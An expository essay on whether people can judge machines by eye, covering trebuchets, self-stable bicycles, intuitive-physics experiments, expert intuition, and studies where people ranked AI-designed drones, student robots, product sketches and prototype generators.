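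Real machines gain less than the model does, because the model's frame is weightless. Range increases roughly with the square of launch speed, so Neel's one-third increase in range needs only about 15% more speed. Karlsson also built a small physical model, which threw a steel nut 1.45 m when anchored and 1.55 m when free to slide.

Karlsson could see no difference between rolling and standing still with a second model, whose counterweight hung from a hinge. The frame was too heavy for the moving parts to shift it much, but a hinge also reduces how much wheels can help. Chevedden and colleagues explain that a hinged counterweight falls straight down during the first part of the throw, and in their simulations such machines passed about 70% of their energy to the projectile. A hinged weight throws farther than one fastened to the beam, though it may look less controlled. After the hinge has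 opened fully, the beam drags the weight sideways, which wastes some energy but also slows the beam and reduces the strain on the frame.

Horsdal's calculations for a large engine with a hinged counterweight and a fixed axle show that high efficiency doesn't require wheels. Wheels help most when the counterweight would otherwise travel in a circle. The onlookers were right that a rolling frame is less steady, but they wrongly took this to mean that it is less effective, when letting the frame move can improve a throw.

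### A bicycle without the effects that were supposed to balance it

A riderless bicycle that is rolling fast enough can stay upright by steering into a fall. If it tips to the right, its front wheel turns right, which brings the wheels back underneath the bicycle. Scientific American's *A Bicycle Built for None* describes two common explanations. One is the gyroscopic effect, which means that a spinning front wheel tends to turn towards the side it leans to. The other is *trail*, the distance between the point where the front wheel touches the ground and the point ahead of it where the steering axis, extended downwards, would meet the ground. Trail makes the wheel follow the steering axis like the caster on a shopping trolley.

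Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, built a bicycle with neither effect. They added wheels that spin in the opposite direction to the main wheels and cancel their angular momentum. They also moved the point where the front wheel touches the ground ahead of the steering axis, which makes the trail negative. When they pushed the rolling bicycle sideways, it recovered by itself and continued upright.

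Other features can turn the wheel into the fall. Kooijman and colleagues point to the position of the front mass and the tilt of the steering axis. A low mass topples faster than a high one, just as a short stick stood on end falls faster than a long one. The time it takes grows with the square root of the height, so a mass at a quarter of the height topples in half the time. If the front assembly has its mass low and ahead of the steering axis, it tends to fall faster than the rear frame. Because the steering joint connects the two, the difference turns the wheel towards the side of the fall.

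People are misled here because the design lacks a part or property they assume is necessary. Someone who has read the usual explanation of how bicycles stay upright would notice the missing trail and predict a fall with some confidence, but someone who knows nothing about bicycles would not notice it. The usual explanation had strong support. According to BikeRadar's *Your bike's secret to staying upright is actually a mystery*, the bicycle team found sign errors in a 1910 analysis by Klein, Noether and Sommerfeld that had made the gyroscopic effect look more important than it is. They also found that David Jones's 1970 calculations about the caster effect applied to a stationary bicycle.

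The experiment's bicycle recovers without help from trail or spinning wheels, which is enough to disprove the claim that every self-stable bicycle needs them. Anyone who rejects a design for lacking them relies on that claim. Both effects may still contribute a great deal in an ordinary bicycle, and the experiment does not show otherwise.

### Designs found by programs

Programs that search for designs don't necessarily produce ones that look orderly. NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in 2006, carried radio antennas that an evolutionary program designed by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the best. Each antenna is a small tangle of irregularly bent wire, like a mangled paper clip, and lacks the symmetry people expect from precision equipment. Symmetry makes an antenna easier to draw and analyse, but an antenna can produce a good radio signal without it.

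A more recent example is a system that designs *linkages*, sets of rigid bars joined by hinges. When a motor turns one bar, a point on another bar traces a curve. Columbia Engineering's *Can AI Build a Machine that Draws a Heart?* describes the system, which was presented at NeurIPS in 2025 and designs linkages to trace a requested shape. The team generated over a million random mechanisms, simulated them all and discarded those that did not move smoothly. They trained the system on videos of the remaining 400,000 or so. Many of its early designs were wrong or impossible to build, but they improved as the system tested them in simulation for about a day. The team asked for a heart and built the resulting mechanism, which drew one.

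A viewer can learn something from a drawing of a linkage. For a flat linkage with n bars, counting the fixed base as one of them, and j simple hinges, the number of independent ways it can move is usually

3(n − 1) − 2j.

In a flat linkage of four bars and four hinges, with one bar fixed, the other three bars have nine degrees of freedom and the hinges remove eight. That leaves one, so a single motor controls the whole motion. But a viewer can't tell from this count what curve the linkage will draw, or even whether the motor can complete a turn. Columbia's system handles only flat linkages with one degree of freedom.

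Suppose a motor turns a 20 mm bar, and two 50 mm bars, joined end to end, connect the far end of that bar to a fixed hinge. If the motor's axle is 75 mm from the hinge, the end of the short bar moves between 55 and 95 mm from the hinge during a full turn. The two 50 mm bars can span up to 100 mm, so the mechanism runs. If the axle is 85 mm from the hinge, the distance would have to reach 105 mm, so the mechanism jams. The two drawings look nearly the same, and neither gives any hint of the curve.

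A linkage that draws a heart need not look like one, so a viewer who expects a machine to resemble its output has nothing to recognise. Even the team that made it finds it hard to read. Jialong Ning, who co-led the work, compares what the system has learned to "a kind of gut intuition that it can't explain". The heart is a single success, though, and Columbia Engineering gives no figures for how closely the curves match the requested shapes. When the system fails on a request, it produces a blurry design, and the team doesn't know whether that means it found no solution or several.

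### Why remembered cases cannot give a rate

The wheeled trebuchet, the test bicycle and the heart-drawing linkage are well known because they worked. If Neel's wheels had shortened the throw, he would probably have taken them off, and few people would have heard about it. People seldom describe strange machines that fail, because the failure surprises nobody.

Lists of strange machines that worked are a poor guide to how often intuition is wrong. Suppose that inventors build 1,000 odd-looking machines and 20 of them work. A writer could find ten striking examples among the 20, yet a person who rejected all 1,000 on sight would have been right 98% of the time. If 500 of the machines worked, the writer could pick the same ten examples, but the person would have been right only half the time.

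Lists of false acceptances have a similar bias. Saimre mentions a medieval siege engine that was found in East Prussia in 1890, when workers pulled down an old church, and that ended up as firewood. Because so few remains exist, historians depend heavily on drawings and written accounts. A chronicler had much more reason to record a trebuchet that wounded its own side than one that looked fine and threw a little short. The overbalanced wheel is an exception because physics rules out every version of it.

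Columbia's collection of random linkages includes the failures, because the team simulated every mechanism before discarding any. Well over half did not move smoothly. But nobody had predicted from their appearance which would run, so the count doesn't measure human judgement. To measure how often looks mislead, researchers would need to collect designs without selecting them for their results, have people judge each one before any test, and then test them all, including those that look hopeless.

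## How people predict what a mechanism will do

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 towers of ten randomly stacked blocks. People rated how likely each tower was to fall, on a scale from 1 to 7, before seeing a physics simulation of what happened. They rated every tower six times. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "falls" or "stands", 66% were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

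### Simulation in the mind

Battaglia and colleagues propose that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which works roughly like the program that moves objects in a video game. A person looking at a tower of blocks estimates where each block is, with small errors. The person then imagines several times what gravity will do, starting each time from slightly different positions and sometimes adding a slight push, and combines the results to judge whether the tower will fall. In the researchers' computer model, the answer is the share of blocks that fall, averaged over the runs.

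An invented tower has three cubes, each 10 cm wide, with centres at horizontal positions of 0 cm (bottom), 3 cm (middle) and 6 cm (top). The tower stands if, measured horizontally, the top cube's centre is less than 5 cm from the middle cube's and the midpoint of those two centres is less than 5 cm from the bottom cube's. These distances are 3 cm and 4.5 cm, so the tower just stands. The table shows five imagined versions, with each cube up to 2 cm out of place.

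| Run | Bottom | Middle | Top | Top to middle | Upper two to bottom | Cubes that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Five of the 15 cubes fall, so the model's answer is one third. At least one cube falls in three out of five runs, although the real tower stands.

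The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average answers. When the researchers removed the errors and the pushes, so that the simulation gave the true result for each tower, the correlation dropped to 0.64. People therefore answered much more like a noisy simulation than an accurate one. One tower stood, though it was delicately balanced, and both people and the noisy model rated it among the least stable. The researchers estimate from the variation in each person's answers that people run only about three to seven simulations per judgement.

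The researchers chose the amount of noise that best fitted people's answers, which makes the 0.92 less impressive than it looks. But they kept the same setting for a second experiment, in which people predicted which way the towers would fall. People's average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers.

The result of a noisy mental simulation depends on how close a tower is to falling, not only on whether it stands, so judgement by eye partly measures robustness. Someone who predicts that a delicately balanced tower will fall is wrong about that tower but right about most towers that look like it. For a machine built by hand, with every part slightly out of place, that prediction may be more useful than one that is correct only for the exact design.

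### Pulleys, gears and glasses of water

Most machines pass motion from one part to the next, whereas a tower only has to stay still. In *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, Hegarty and Sims (1994) showed 33 students diagrams of two pulley systems and asked whether statements about them were true, such as that the upper left pulley turns anticlockwise when someone pulls the rope. Hegarty and Sims had used a paper-folding test to divide the students into groups with high and low spatial ability. The table gives the low-ability group's errors and the whole sample's average response times.

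| Position of the part in the chain of motion | Errors, system 1 | Errors, system 2 | Time, system 1 | Time, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 2% | 2% | 7.1 s | 7.1 s |
| Middle | 8% | 22% | 8.7 s | 8.6 s |
| End | 42% | 31% | 11.1 s | 10.8 s |

Guessing between two possible answers would produce 50% errors, so these students were close to guessing about the last parts of system 1. The high-ability group made about 3% errors overall, with no reliable increase along the chain, but took just as long. Errors and response times did not increase in this way for statements about how the parts were connected, which did not require imagining motion.

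People need steadily more time for each pulley from the first to the last, which suggests that they start at the rope and work out one part at a time. If they could picture the whole machine moving at once, the last pulley would take no longer than the first. Their eye movements fit this explanation. According to *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004), people asked about one pulley look at it and at the parts before it, but not at the parts after it.

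Working this way requires remembering earlier results. In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty built a computer model of the process for a simple two-pulley system. The model needed room for four items in its memory to finish, or three if it deleted parts it no longer needed. People can get around the same limit by taking notes. When Hegarty and a colleague let people write on the diagrams, those with low spatial ability who took notes made fewer errors than those who did not.

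People also use rules. In experiments by Schwartz and Black that Hegarty describes, people first imagined each gear in a row turning. Once they noticed that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, they used that rule instead. Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, likewise conclude that mechanical reasoning combines simulation with beliefs and mental shortcuts. One reliable shortcut is that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt turn the same way.

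Such rules are quick, but people can apply them too widely or too narrowly. Suppose three gears are arranged in a triangle, each meshing with the other two. If the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise. The third would then have to turn clockwise to mesh with the second and anticlockwise to mesh with the first, so none of the gears can move. Someone who checks only one pair at a time would find nothing wrong. People also applied a rule too widely when they believed that a bicycle needs trail or spinning wheels to balance itself.

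What people can predict also depends on how they go about it. In another study that Hegarty describes, people considered a wide glass and a narrow glass of equal height, filled to the same level, and judged how far each could tilt before the water poured out. They did very badly when they answered from what they knew. When they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass to show the answer, they were almost always right. The water reaches the rim when

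tan(tilt) = 2 × (distance from water to rim) / (width of glass).

When the water is 3 cm below the rim, a glass 6 cm wide starts to pour when tilted 45 degrees, and one 10 cm wide at 31 degrees. An engineer who handles a model may therefore predict its behaviour better than one who studies a drawing, although the experiment tested only glasses.

### Wheels

People misjudge how rolling wheels move, even though wheels are common. *Understanding wheel dynamics* (Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan, 1990) reports five experiments in which undergraduates made large errors, both when they solved problems about wheels and when they watched wheels in motion. Bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers had similar misunderstandings.

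A wheel that rolls down a slope without slipping accelerates at

a = g sin α / (1 + k),

where α is the angle of the slope. The number k measures how far the wheel's mass lies from its centre, and is ½ for a solid disc and 1 for a thin hoop. The hoop therefore takes about 15% longer than the disc to reach the bottom. The wheel's total mass and its size don't appear in the formula, but people often suppose that both matter.

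Proffitt and colleagues attribute these errors to the number of properties that affect the motion. A person can predict how an object falls by following only its centre of mass, but predicting how a wheel rolls also requires considering how its mass is distributed, and people don't spontaneously combine the two. In *Understanding natural dynamics*, Proffitt and Gilden (1989) had already argued that people can use only one conspicuous property well when they judge motion. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991) report in *Observer properties for understanding dynamical displays* that physics lessons help little.

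People also misjudge the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. The point stops for an instant when it touches the ground and never moves backwards, so its path is a row of arches. In *The Curtate Cycloid Illusion*, people drew small loops at the bottom of the path, and showing them a moving wheel did not correct the mistake. People with high spatial ability were less likely to make it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the simulation theory. Noise in what people see should make their answers about hoops and discs less certain, but it should not make them believe that total mass matters. People must either leave something out when they simulate wheels or use a rule instead.

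### Judgements that break the rules of probability

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) presents a stronger challenge. People watched short video clips of a pink ball falling towards a hole in a field of grass while a cannonball flew across its path. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People estimated how likely the ball was to end up on the grass. When the same scene was repeated, they estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the ball and the ball would then end up on the grass.

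The ball can't be more likely to be hit and land on the grass than to land on the grass. If someone imagines the scene ten times and the ball is hit and lands on the grass in four of them, it lands on the grass in at least four. Anyone who answers by counting imagined outcomes should therefore never rate the combination higher. But the 60 people in the first experiment rated the combination at 44.7% on average and the single event at 37.4%. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*, and psychologists already knew it from questions about people's jobs and opinions.

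A second experiment, with 180 people, tested whether the wording was to blame. Three versions of the combined question all produced the effect, with no clear difference between them. A third, with 100 people, used new scenes:

| Scene | Combined event | Single event |
|---|---|---|
| Two balls fly towards a bucket | 43.2% | 33.1% |
| A ball may bounce off a board into a tube | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| A still tower includes a block of unknown weight | 44.8% | 40.0% |

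*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the effect in some new kinds of scene but not in others.

Supporters of the simulation theory replied in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2022). They suggest that people imagine only the objects that seem relevant to the question. A question about the ball and the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out. Their estimate that the ball lands on the grass is then

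s × [h × a + (1 − h) × b] + (1 − s) × b,

where s is the probability that they include the cannonball and h is the chance that it hits the ball. The ball's chance of landing on the grass is a after a hit and b without one.

Suppose the ball starts above the hole, with h = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05. The combined question mentions the cannonball, so people include it and answer 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Someone who always included the cannonball would answer 73% to the simple question and would not commit the fallacy. If people include it 87% of the time, the average answer to the simple question falls to 64%, 8 points below the answer to the combined one.

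The figure of 87% best fitted the answers of 60 people to 15 scenes. With it, the correlation between the predicted and actual gaps was 0.91. The theory also predicts where the fallacy disappears. In scenes like those of Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, people rated the combined event 9 points higher than the single one, but over all 15 scenes they rated it 6 points lower, as they should. This is a good but incomplete answer to the cannonball result, because people also committed the fallacy in a few scenes where the model predicts almost none, and Bass and colleagues did not test the tower with the block of unknown weight.

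Researchers still disagree about how much people rely on mental simulation. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys' brains, cites recent experiments in which people relied on quick, inflexible habits instead. Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, are looking for the fallacy in simple visual tasks, where people are less likely to misread the question. The evidence so far best fits a mixture in which people simulate coarsely, leave parts out and use rules when they have them.

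People could badly misjudge a machine if they leave parts out when they imagine it working. For example, someone predicting how far a trebuchet will throw may imagine the arm and the stone moving while the frame stays still, and so miss the benefit of wheels. Because of the conjunction fallacy, a detailed account of how a machine works may also make its success seem more likely, even though every extra step could fail. Neither effect has direct support from experiments on machines, but going through the parts one at a time could guard against both.

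### Thinking that one understands

People also overrate how well they understand devices. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it much weaker for facts, procedures and stories than for explanations of how things work.

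The illusion was strongest for mechanisms people can see. They can partly figure out how the mechanism works as they look at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they already have. So although seeing the parts helps people understand a machine, an open frame and visible gears may also inspire more confidence than they should.

*The science of cycology* (Lawson, 2006) tested people's understanding of bicycles directly by having them add the missing frame parts, pedals and chain to a sketch, and pick the correct arrangement from sets of pictures. Many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels. A bicycle built that way could hardly steer, because a chain has to stay nearly in one plane. Cycling experts made fewer errors but still made some, as did people with a real bicycle in front of them.

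Poor drawing can't explain all of these errors, since people also chose pictures of bicycles that would not work, although they had seen working ones all their lives. People can recognise a bicycle from two wheels, a saddle and handlebars in roughly the right places, so daily experience gives them little reason to learn where the chain goes.

### Which machines people should judge well

People should be best at judging by eye whether a static structure will stand. That depends mainly on where its weight lies relative to its supports, and a picture shows most of this. People should also do well when a mechanism has few parts. If someone predicts each link in a chain of motion correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, they will get every link right 77% of the time with five links and 60% of the time with ten.

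Drawings don't show how scale affects a structure. If a builder doubles every dimension of a wooden frame, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-section of its beams only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. At ten times the size, the stress is ten times as great, though the frame looks the same on paper. Experience with furniture and hand tools is a guide only to things of about the same size as those objects.

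Spinning parts should be hard to judge for the same reason wheels are. Timed sequences should be hard to judge because small delays have large effects. A sling that turns twice a second moves through 14 degrees in 20 milliseconds, the estimated delay in the pouch of the Aarhus trebuchet, and nobody can imagine a throw that precisely. Some mechanisms, such as the linkage that jams when its axle is slightly too far from the hinge, also need their parts positioned more exactly than the eye can judge.

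Hidden mass and friction are a different kind of problem, because the viewer lacks information that might be easy to use. Battaglia and colleagues repeated the tower experiment with some blocks ten times as heavy as others, coloured to show which were which. People took the weights into account. Their answers correlated at 0.80 with a model that included the weights and at 0.63 with one that ignored them. Labelling the heavy parts of a drawing might therefore improve people's judgement more than practice would.

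Most machines have some features that are easy to judge and others that are hard. People can assess a catapult's frame quite well but not its release, which is consistent with the Besiege machines that looked sound but failed to throw. However, these expectations come from laboratory tasks with simple objects such as blocks and pulleys, and a complete machine may pose other difficulties.

### When to trust an expert's eye

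Experience might improve an engineer's predictions. Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied the quick and often good decisions of fire commanders, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the signs that experts notice to predict what happens, and the experts must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

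Someone who has built and fired trebuchets for years meets both conditions, at least for ordinary trebuchets, because the laws of mechanics are regular and each throw gives a result within seconds. A designer of structures that fail only after decades of wear gets feedback too late to learn much from it. Bicycle racers get plenty of feedback about speed, but speed depends on wind, tyres and effort as well as wheels, which may be why racers understand wheels no better than students do.

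Practice with feedback doesn't always improve people's predictions. The people who judged block towers saw the correct result after each of 360 answers but got no better. A second group, which received no feedback, gave almost the same answers. Perhaps 360 trials were too few, or people were already seeing the positions of the blocks as precisely as they could.

A new kind of design can break the first condition even though the laws of physics stay the same. The engineer has learned which visible signs went with success among earlier machines. If those machines all had thick beams and short slings because builders copied one another, the engineer can't have learned from them what happens with thin beams and long slings. A program that searches for designs need not keep to the old proportions. The engineer's knowledge of particular relations, such as how sling length should compare with arm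 length, may still apply if the new machine works on the same principle. But the machine may give a general impression of looking wrong only because it is unfamiliar.

Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is accurate, because experts often don't notice when they have moved beyond the tasks they are good at. An engineer can check their intuition about a new kind of machine by ranking the first ten or so by expected performance before anyone tests them, then comparing the ranking with the test results. If the ranking is no better than chance, years of success with older machines are no reason to trust the engineer's intuition about the new ones.

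## How well judgement by eye predicts measured performance

Only a few studies compare people's judgements of machines with a separate measure of how well the machines work. They cover drones, student robots, household products, small water-powered generators and a mixed set of inventions. People did slightly better than guessing in some studies and far worse in others.

### Choosing drones from pictures, data or both

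Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 160 people to pick the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16. They were 29 student drone hobbyists, 127 engineering students and 4 aerospace professionals. An AI system had designed the drones from real off-the-shelf components, and a simulator had calculated how each would fly. People judged every set in three forms: 3D pictures they could rotate, a table and chart of performance data, and both together. The data covered hover time, travel distance, mass, top speed, battery voltage, cost and maximum lift.

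In the brief printed in the appendix, a fire department wants a drone to watch wildfires. It must hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kg of equipment, climb quickly and stay steady in crosswinds.

To decide which drone was best, Xu and colleagues gave equal weight to hover time, maximum thrust, cost and effective lift, which is the load a drone can carry on top of its own weight. Their method, TOPSIS, compares each drone with an imaginary ideal one that has the best value in the set on every measure, and with an imaginary worst one. In its usual form the score is

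(distance from worst) / (distance from ideal + distance from worst),

so a drone that matches the ideal scores 1. In the set of two, one drone is better on all four measures, so it scores 1 and the other scores 0.

The table combines the results from all 160 people. The hover times are averages for the drones they chose, calculated from the pick rates and simulated figures in the appendix.

| Drones in the set | Result | Random choice | Pictures | Data | Both |
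|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chose the best drone | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
| 2 | Average hover time | 320 s | 235 s | 422 s | 350 s |
| 8 | Chose the best drone | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 8 | Average hover time | 226 s | 240 s | 279 s | 268 s |
| 16 | Chose the best drone | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | Average hover time | 151 s | 129 s | 211 s | 193 s |

With pictures alone, people picked the best drone much less often than they would have by choosing at random. In the set of 16, only one person out of 160 chose it. This happened because the best drone in all three sets was unconventional, and people strongly preferred conventional drones, which are symmetrical and have all their propellers level with the body. In the set of eight, the three conventional drones together received 82% of the choices. In the set of 16, the five conventional drones received 89%.

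People gave practical reasons for preferring symmetry. Some expected a symmetrical drone to hover longer, and others thought it would be easier to manufacture or cheaper to maintain. The pick rates show that people also preferred drones with short arms for the size of their propellers, although the paper's text states the opposite.

The appendix also supplies correlations between looks and scores, which the Besiege experiments lacked. Across the 16 drones, a drone's share of the picture-only choices has a correlation of about −0.27 with its hover time and 0.02 with its maximum lift. In the set of eight, the figures are 0.25 and −0.13. With so few drones, none of these is clearly different from zero, so people seem to have learned almost nothing about simulated performance from the pictures. They did worse than chance at finding the best drone because it happened to look odd each time, not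 because they generally preferred poor drones. In the set of eight, the drones they chose by picture hovered slightly longer than the average drone.

People chose the best drone less often when they had both pictures and data than when they had data alone. In the set of two, 155 people chose the odd-looking drone from data alone. Once they could also see it, 55 of them switched to the conventional one, which hovers half as long, lifts about half as much and costs $187 more. In the set of 16, a plain six-propeller drone's share of the choices rose from 9% to 36%. In all three sets, the drop in students choosing the best drone was too large to put down to chance. Among the hobbyists, the drop in the set of 16 could have been due to chance.

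Performance fell less than accuracy, because accuracy counts choosing the second-best drone as an error even when it hovers almost as long as the best. Adding pictures to the data reduced the average hover time of the chosen drones by 17% in the set of two, 4% in the set of eight and 9% in the set of 16.

### Reasons for caution about the drone result

The comparison between data and pictures is lopsided. The data include hover time, lift and cost, which are most of what defines the best drone. People with the data had to read a table and weigh the numbers, whereas people with only pictures had to predict those numbers, so the first group was almost certain to do better. An engineer who has not yet tested a design has no such table. The more useful finding is that many people who had the table set it aside because of how a drone looked.

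Which drone is best could depend on the ranking method, though not in the set of two, where one drone is better on every measure that Xu and colleagues ranked. In the set of 16, the strongest rival to the top-ranked drone is a cheaper one that nobody chose from its picture, so ranking it first would make judgement by eye look even less accurate.

The result for the set of eight is less secure. A customer who cared mainly about hover time and price would prefer a conventional drone that hovers two seconds longer than the official best and costs $372 less. This drone received 17% of the choices with pictures alone, 24% with data alone and 32% with both, so if it counts as the best, adding pictures to the data would have improved accuracy. But it can carry only 7 kg, which rules it out if the fire department's 10 kg minimum applied to this set. Some people may have missed this because the table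 showed a maximum lift of 10.8 kg, which includes the drone's own weight.

The simulated figures are also inconsistent. The drone that won in the set of two has a maximum thrust of 287 newtons, which can hold up about 29 kg, but its listed maximum lift is 50 kg. The same mismatch affects 25 of the 26 drones. As Xu and colleagues define thrust and lift, the two figures can't both be right. The ranking also counts lifting power twice, because thrust and lift are two of its four measures and describe nearly the same ability.

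People may have seen something in the pictures that the simulator left out. The brief was for a drone that stays steady in crosswinds, which no number in the table measured. People had also read in the instructions that a design might not work in real life and that they should consider factors the AI had not simulated. One of the aerospace professionals recognised the best of the eight drones from its figures, pointed out flaws that could make it impractical, and chose one that looked more reliable. A student wrote of the drone with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Xu and colleagues accept that such people may have been right. Nobody built the drones, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 55 people who switched had noticed a real fault and how many were only put off by an unfamiliar shape.

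The study also has only three best drones, however many people judged them, so the table's three figures for pictures are not an estimate of how often people misjudge drones in general. If the better drone in the set of two had been the conventional one, the same preference would have been 89% accurate from pictures alone.

### Ranking robots and household products

People may judge machines more accurately by eye when they know the machines' task and parts well. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a second-year course centres on a contest between robots that the students build. In 2008 the robots had to pick up rubber balls, foam cylinders and toy beavers and put each kind in a different container. Evans, Katsikopoulos and Foster (2009), in *Coherence and Correspondence in Engineering Design Evaluations*, displayed ten of the robots on a table on the day of the contest. They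 asked 49 students from the course to look at pairs of robots, without touching them, and predict which would win a match.

Each student answered two questions about a pair of robots before predicting the winner, and did this for four pairs. The questions encouraged analysis for two of the pairs (for example, which robot weighed more or had more parts) and intuition for the other two (for example, which robot was faster or more elegant). Students predicted the winner more accurately after the intuitive questions. If the type of question made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

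Evans and colleagues don't report how often the students were right or how much accuracy differed between the two kinds of question. The intuitive questions may also have helped for a reason unrelated to intuition. Two of them asked which robot was faster and which was more robust, and those qualities help a robot win more directly than weight or number of parts. The final question also differed slightly, since after the analytical questions it asked what each robot would score. The setup favoured intuition too, because students had the robots in front of them, no data and little time. Half of the instructors surveyed still expected the analytical questions to work better.

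Another difficulty is that Evans and colleagues compared the students' predictions with a ranking that local designers and professors had agreed on, not with the contest scores. This was reasonable, because the scores varied widely between rounds. One robot scored 282 points in one round and 0 in the next, and another went from 100 to 1,248. Loose wires, driving mistakes and opponents who blocked the way all affected the results. When the researchers used the raw scores, nothing they tested reached statistical significance.

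The paper defends the expert ranking by reporting a correlation of about 98% between it and contest performance, but also mentions a robot that the experts ranked quite low and that had a very high average score. If the experts ranked that robot ninth and it came second in the contest, with the seven robots in between each moving down one place, the correlation between the two rankings would be only 0.66. The 98% is hard to reconcile with such a robot, or with the raw scores, which don't show the same effect. The students may have been predicting what experienced designers think of a robot, and that opinion is itself partly a judgement by eye.

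*The effect of sketch and render quality and design experience* (Detchprohm, Schauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better drawing makes a product seem to work better. The researchers were looking for *illusory correlation*, seeing a connection between unconnected things. An artist drew four coffee makers, four devices for washing clothes and four pairs of scissors, each in eight styles from a rough outline to a shaded picture. Seventy undergraduates and 21 graduate students in mechanical engineering courses ranked the products in each group on questions such as which works most effectively and which is most comfortable to use. They had about 12 seconds for each ranking, and the researchers discarded rankings that took more than 30 seconds.

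The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 to 1. Tau between drawing quality and product rank was about −0.01, which is not reliably different from zero. Students ranked products slightly higher on function when the drawing was at the second of the four levels of finish, but more polish did not raise the rankings further. People who judge a concept from a drawing can apparently disregard how well it is drawn, at least for products they know.

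Detchprohm and colleagues also compared the students' answers about function with a baseline. Tau was 0.195, which in rankings without ties would mean the students put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Tau was 0.176 for the undergraduates and 0.254 for the graduate students, or about 59% and 63% of pairs. The difference between the two groups is statistically reliable, and the researchers credit it to design education. But the graduate students were also four years older on average, and may have used more coffee makers.

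The baseline came from product specifications and, for qualities such as comfort, from customers' star ratings. Nobody tested the products for the study. Ratings from people who have used a product reflect how well it serves its purpose better than many laboratory measurements would, but they may also reflect price, delivery or looks. The students probably recognised several products, such as the French press, and answered some questions from memory.

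Detchprohm and colleagues did not measure how unusual each product seemed, so their result doesn't conflict with the drone study. They describe earlier research in which people rated attractive designs as more novel but less functional and useful. If that holds more widely, a more attractive design can seem less functional.

### Forecasting a figure

An engineer can know which of two machines is better without knowing whether either is good enough. *Design delusions and prototyping* (Ege, Goudswaard and colleagues, 2024) studied five teams competing to build a small generator that runs on rainwater. Nearly all the members were doctoral students in engineering. Halfway through, each team gave a lowest and a highest estimate of its generator's final efficiency, the share of the water's energy it would convert to electricity.

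The organisers tested the finished generators with 5 litres of water from a height of 10 m. The falling water released about 500 joules over 58 seconds, so the available power was about 8.6 watts. The best generator produced 0.57 watts. Each prediction below is the middle of that team's range.

| Team | Physical prototypes by halfway | Predicted efficiency | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
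| 1 | 20 | 25% | 1.79% |
| 2 | 28 | 15% | 6.66% |
| 3 | 3 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 18% | 1.17% |

Every team overestimated how well its design would perform. Team 2 came closest but still expected more than twice what it got, while teams 1 and 5 expected about 15 times what they got. Team 3's generator couldn't turn the motor. Team 4 never completed a working design, so its result is listed as zero without a test.

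The two most confident teams did worst. Ege and colleagues report a correlation of −0.84 between predicted and measured efficiency, but their table gives about −0.76. Correlating measured efficiency with the size of each team's error does give −0.84, so they may have reported the wrong figure. That correlation would be partly automatic, because a team with a low result tends to have a large error whatever it predicted.

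With only five teams, even a correlation of −0.76 is weak evidence that more confident teams do worse. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.98 to 0.37. If predictions and results were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up in about one contest in seven. The evidence that teams overestimate is stronger, because all five did, most of them by a huge margin.

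Ege and colleagues call the gap between what designers believe about their work and its real state "design delusion", and they suggest that early prototypes reduce it. One plausible way is by letting designers feel a problem directly, as they could in the contest. The generator had to use a stepper motor, which is much harder to turn once it is connected to the circuit that draws power from it, and anyone who connected the two could feel this by turning the shaft by hand. Halfway through the contest, team 2 was already measuring the power from a complete machine, while team 4 was making cardboard models and team 3 was testing how water flowed from a hose.

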